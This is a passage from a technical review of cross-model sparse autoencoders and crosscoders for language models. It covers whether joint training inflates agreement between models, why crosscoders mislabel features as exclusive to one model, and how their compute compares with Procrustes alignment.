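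*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses a method closer to GPA. It first maps every model into a common space, much like the consensus space, and then trains one ordinary SAE there without labels for which model each vector came from. With 32 latents active per input, two models shared about 24, an overlap of about 0.6 (shared latents divided by all latents active in either model). The overlap was the same for OLMo, which was not in the SAE's training data.

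### Whether training manufactures the agreement

A high correlation between models is weaker evidence of a shared dictionary if the training objective rewards it. SharedSAE usually selects latents jointly across models, and step 4 penalises any latent whose values in one model don't help reconstruct another. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three criteria for a shared dictionary: that the same latents are selected for each model, and that their values are correlated. Training does not directly optimise the third, that the latents mean the same thing in each model.

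Their main reply is the test with each model running alone. When the models choose jointly, a latent is active in all of them or in none, which raises the correlation automatically. Choosing alone removes that help:

| Dictionary | Median correlation, joint choice | Median correlation, each model alone | Variance explained, each model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
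| Universal SAE | – | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 | 0.83 |

SPARC had the highest correlation under joint choice and none when the models ran alone, so the objection is right about at least one method. The zero exaggerates its failure, though. Gemma-3 used only about 7,700 of SPARC's latents, and on those it had correlations of 0.74–0.77 with the other models. Most of the rest were rarely active latents on which the models didn't agree. (The correlations for SPARC and the universal SAE also come from shorter training runs than the last column.)

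For SharedSAE, the test shows that each model's activations alone are enough to select many of the same latents on text not used to train the dictionary. Of the 128 latents selected for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance. On Wikipedia, which was not part of the training text, the median correlation was 0.72.

But the encoders were trained to choose latents that the other models could use, and they still do so when a model is run alone. When Ognev and colleagues trained a version without the cross-reconstruction penalty, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap between the 50 inputs that most activated a latent in each model fell from 20 to 10. So the penalty produces a good part of the agreement, and the joint choice of latents still pushed the models together without it.

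Adding a model to a frozen dictionary is a better test in one respect, because the new model had no influence on the latents. But its encoder was still trained using latents learned from the original models, so this agreement also results from training.

I think joint training mostly selects a common description rather than inventing one. Many dictionaries can describe a model's activations about equally well, which is why two SAEs trained on the same model can disagree. Training one dictionary on four models together can settle on one that suits all of them, and the loss of only 3.4% of the explained variance shows that such a dictionary exists. But this doesn't show that any of the four networks uses these latents as its own units. Some of the agreement may also come from the shared text, and a comparison with untrained networks would show how much.

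Measures that training did not directly optimise give positive but weaker evidence. Ognev and colleagues computed the similarities between decoder directions within each model and compared them across models. The agreement was 0.31, compared with 0 for shuffled latents. A rotation would preserve these similarities exactly and give 1, so even latents that correspond by construction are far from being rotated copies.

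The latents' effects also agreed only partly across models. When Ognev and colleagues strengthened the same latent in two models, the typical overlap between the 30 tokens it promoted most in each was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. This measure understates the agreement in meaning because it doesn't count translations as matches. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma-3 and its Chinese equivalent in Qwen3. Other latents promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

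### Features that only one model has

A crosscoder can represent a feature that exists in only one model by giving its latent a direction of length zero in the other. Researchers use this to compare a base model with a version trained further, for instance as a chat assistant. If a latent's direction is long in the chat model and close to zero in the base model, they label the latent exclusive to the chat model.

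*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this label is often wrong. The original crosscoder penalises each latent by its activation times the sum of its direction lengths in the two models. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.2 per unit. For a true contribution c, training finds the learned contribution x that minimises (c − x)² + 0.2x, which is x = c − 0.1. The chat contribution shrinks to 0.9 and the base contribution shrinks to zero, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model also has it.

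The same penalty also allows a shared feature to split in two. If a feature has strength 1 in both models, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whether one shared latent represents it or each model has its own latent. The reconstruction is also identical, so training doesn't favor the shared latent. BatchTopK, an alternative that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, favors the shared version because it uses one latent instead of two.

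To find false labels, Minder and colleagues measured how well a latent labeled as exclusive to one model helped reconstruct the other model's activations. They scaled the latent to fit each model and counted the label as false if the ratio of the two scale factors was above 0.6.

| Further training | Labelled exclusive, original penalty | Of these, false | Labelled exclusive, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
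|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |

With the original penalty, about half or more of the exclusive labels were false for every pair. BatchTopK did much better on the chat models, but in the last two rows it had no false exclusive labels only because it found no exclusive latents.

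That may be a sign of the opposite bias. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1 in one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that this competition also distorts the exclusive latents that survive. In real models, these were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to unrelated things. An exclusive latent apparently has to combine several features to reduce the error enough to stay in the dictionary. In artificial data, the effect appeared with 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not with 4,096 latents for 450.

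One remedy is to reserve some latents for each model and prevent them from reconstructing the other, as Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. On artificial data with 2,048 known features, of which 102 were exclusive, this method found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false ones too. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-Chinese-government narratives in Qwen. Strengthening or weakening such latents changed the models' answers in the expected way. However, researchers choose how many latents to reserve, so that number can't be used to estimate how many exclusive features a model has.

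Latents learned from models with different architectures may not separate clearly into shared and exclusive ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. The relative lengths of the latents' directions did not form three clear groups, so the boundary between shared and exclusive latents depended on an adjusted cut-off.

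Ognev and colleagues found that only 24 of SharedSAE's latents (0.07%) responded in just one model, 21 of them in Gemma-3. This is weak evidence of how much the models differ, because the training penalises latents that don't help to reconstruct the other models' activations. Any features peculiar to one model are more likely to be in the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) gives each model a private dictionary alongside the shared one. For three image models, the shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. The same problem of interpretation arises here, because the training objective also rewards good reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone.

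### Training compute against a closed-form map

Shared dictionaries and Procrustes alignment of activations both need every model to process the same inputs, so neither solves the problem of unpaired data. Procrustes alignment uses much less data and computation. SharedSAE trained 478 million parameters on 3.9 million aligned positions, which took about four hours on one GPU. A Procrustes fit can use a few hundred or a few thousand sentences and needs only one singular value decomposition, with no seed or training schedule to choose.

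Training one shared dictionary for four models takes only modestly more compute than training four separate SAEs of the same size, because the separate SAEs have as many parameters in total. Crosscoders can require more. When Lindsey and colleagues trained one on all the layers of an 18-layer model, it needed about twice the training compute of separate SAEs to reach the same loss at large budgets.

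Ognev and colleagues also tried to attach Gemma-3 to a frozen dictionary. They used a linear map to take Gemma-3's activations into Qwen3's activation space, applied Qwen3's encoder and decoder, and used a second map to return to Gemma-3's space. This kept 69% of the explained variance of a separate SAE, compared with 98% for a newly trained encoder and decoder. A Procrustes rotation did worse than the linear map. The linear map was much better at finding the right latents than at reconstructing the activations, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.785 for the trained encoder.

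A simple map may therefore be enough to suggest which existing labels apply in a new model, especially if a researcher already has a well-labelled SAE. A shared dictionary would replace that SAE, and someone would have to label the new latents.
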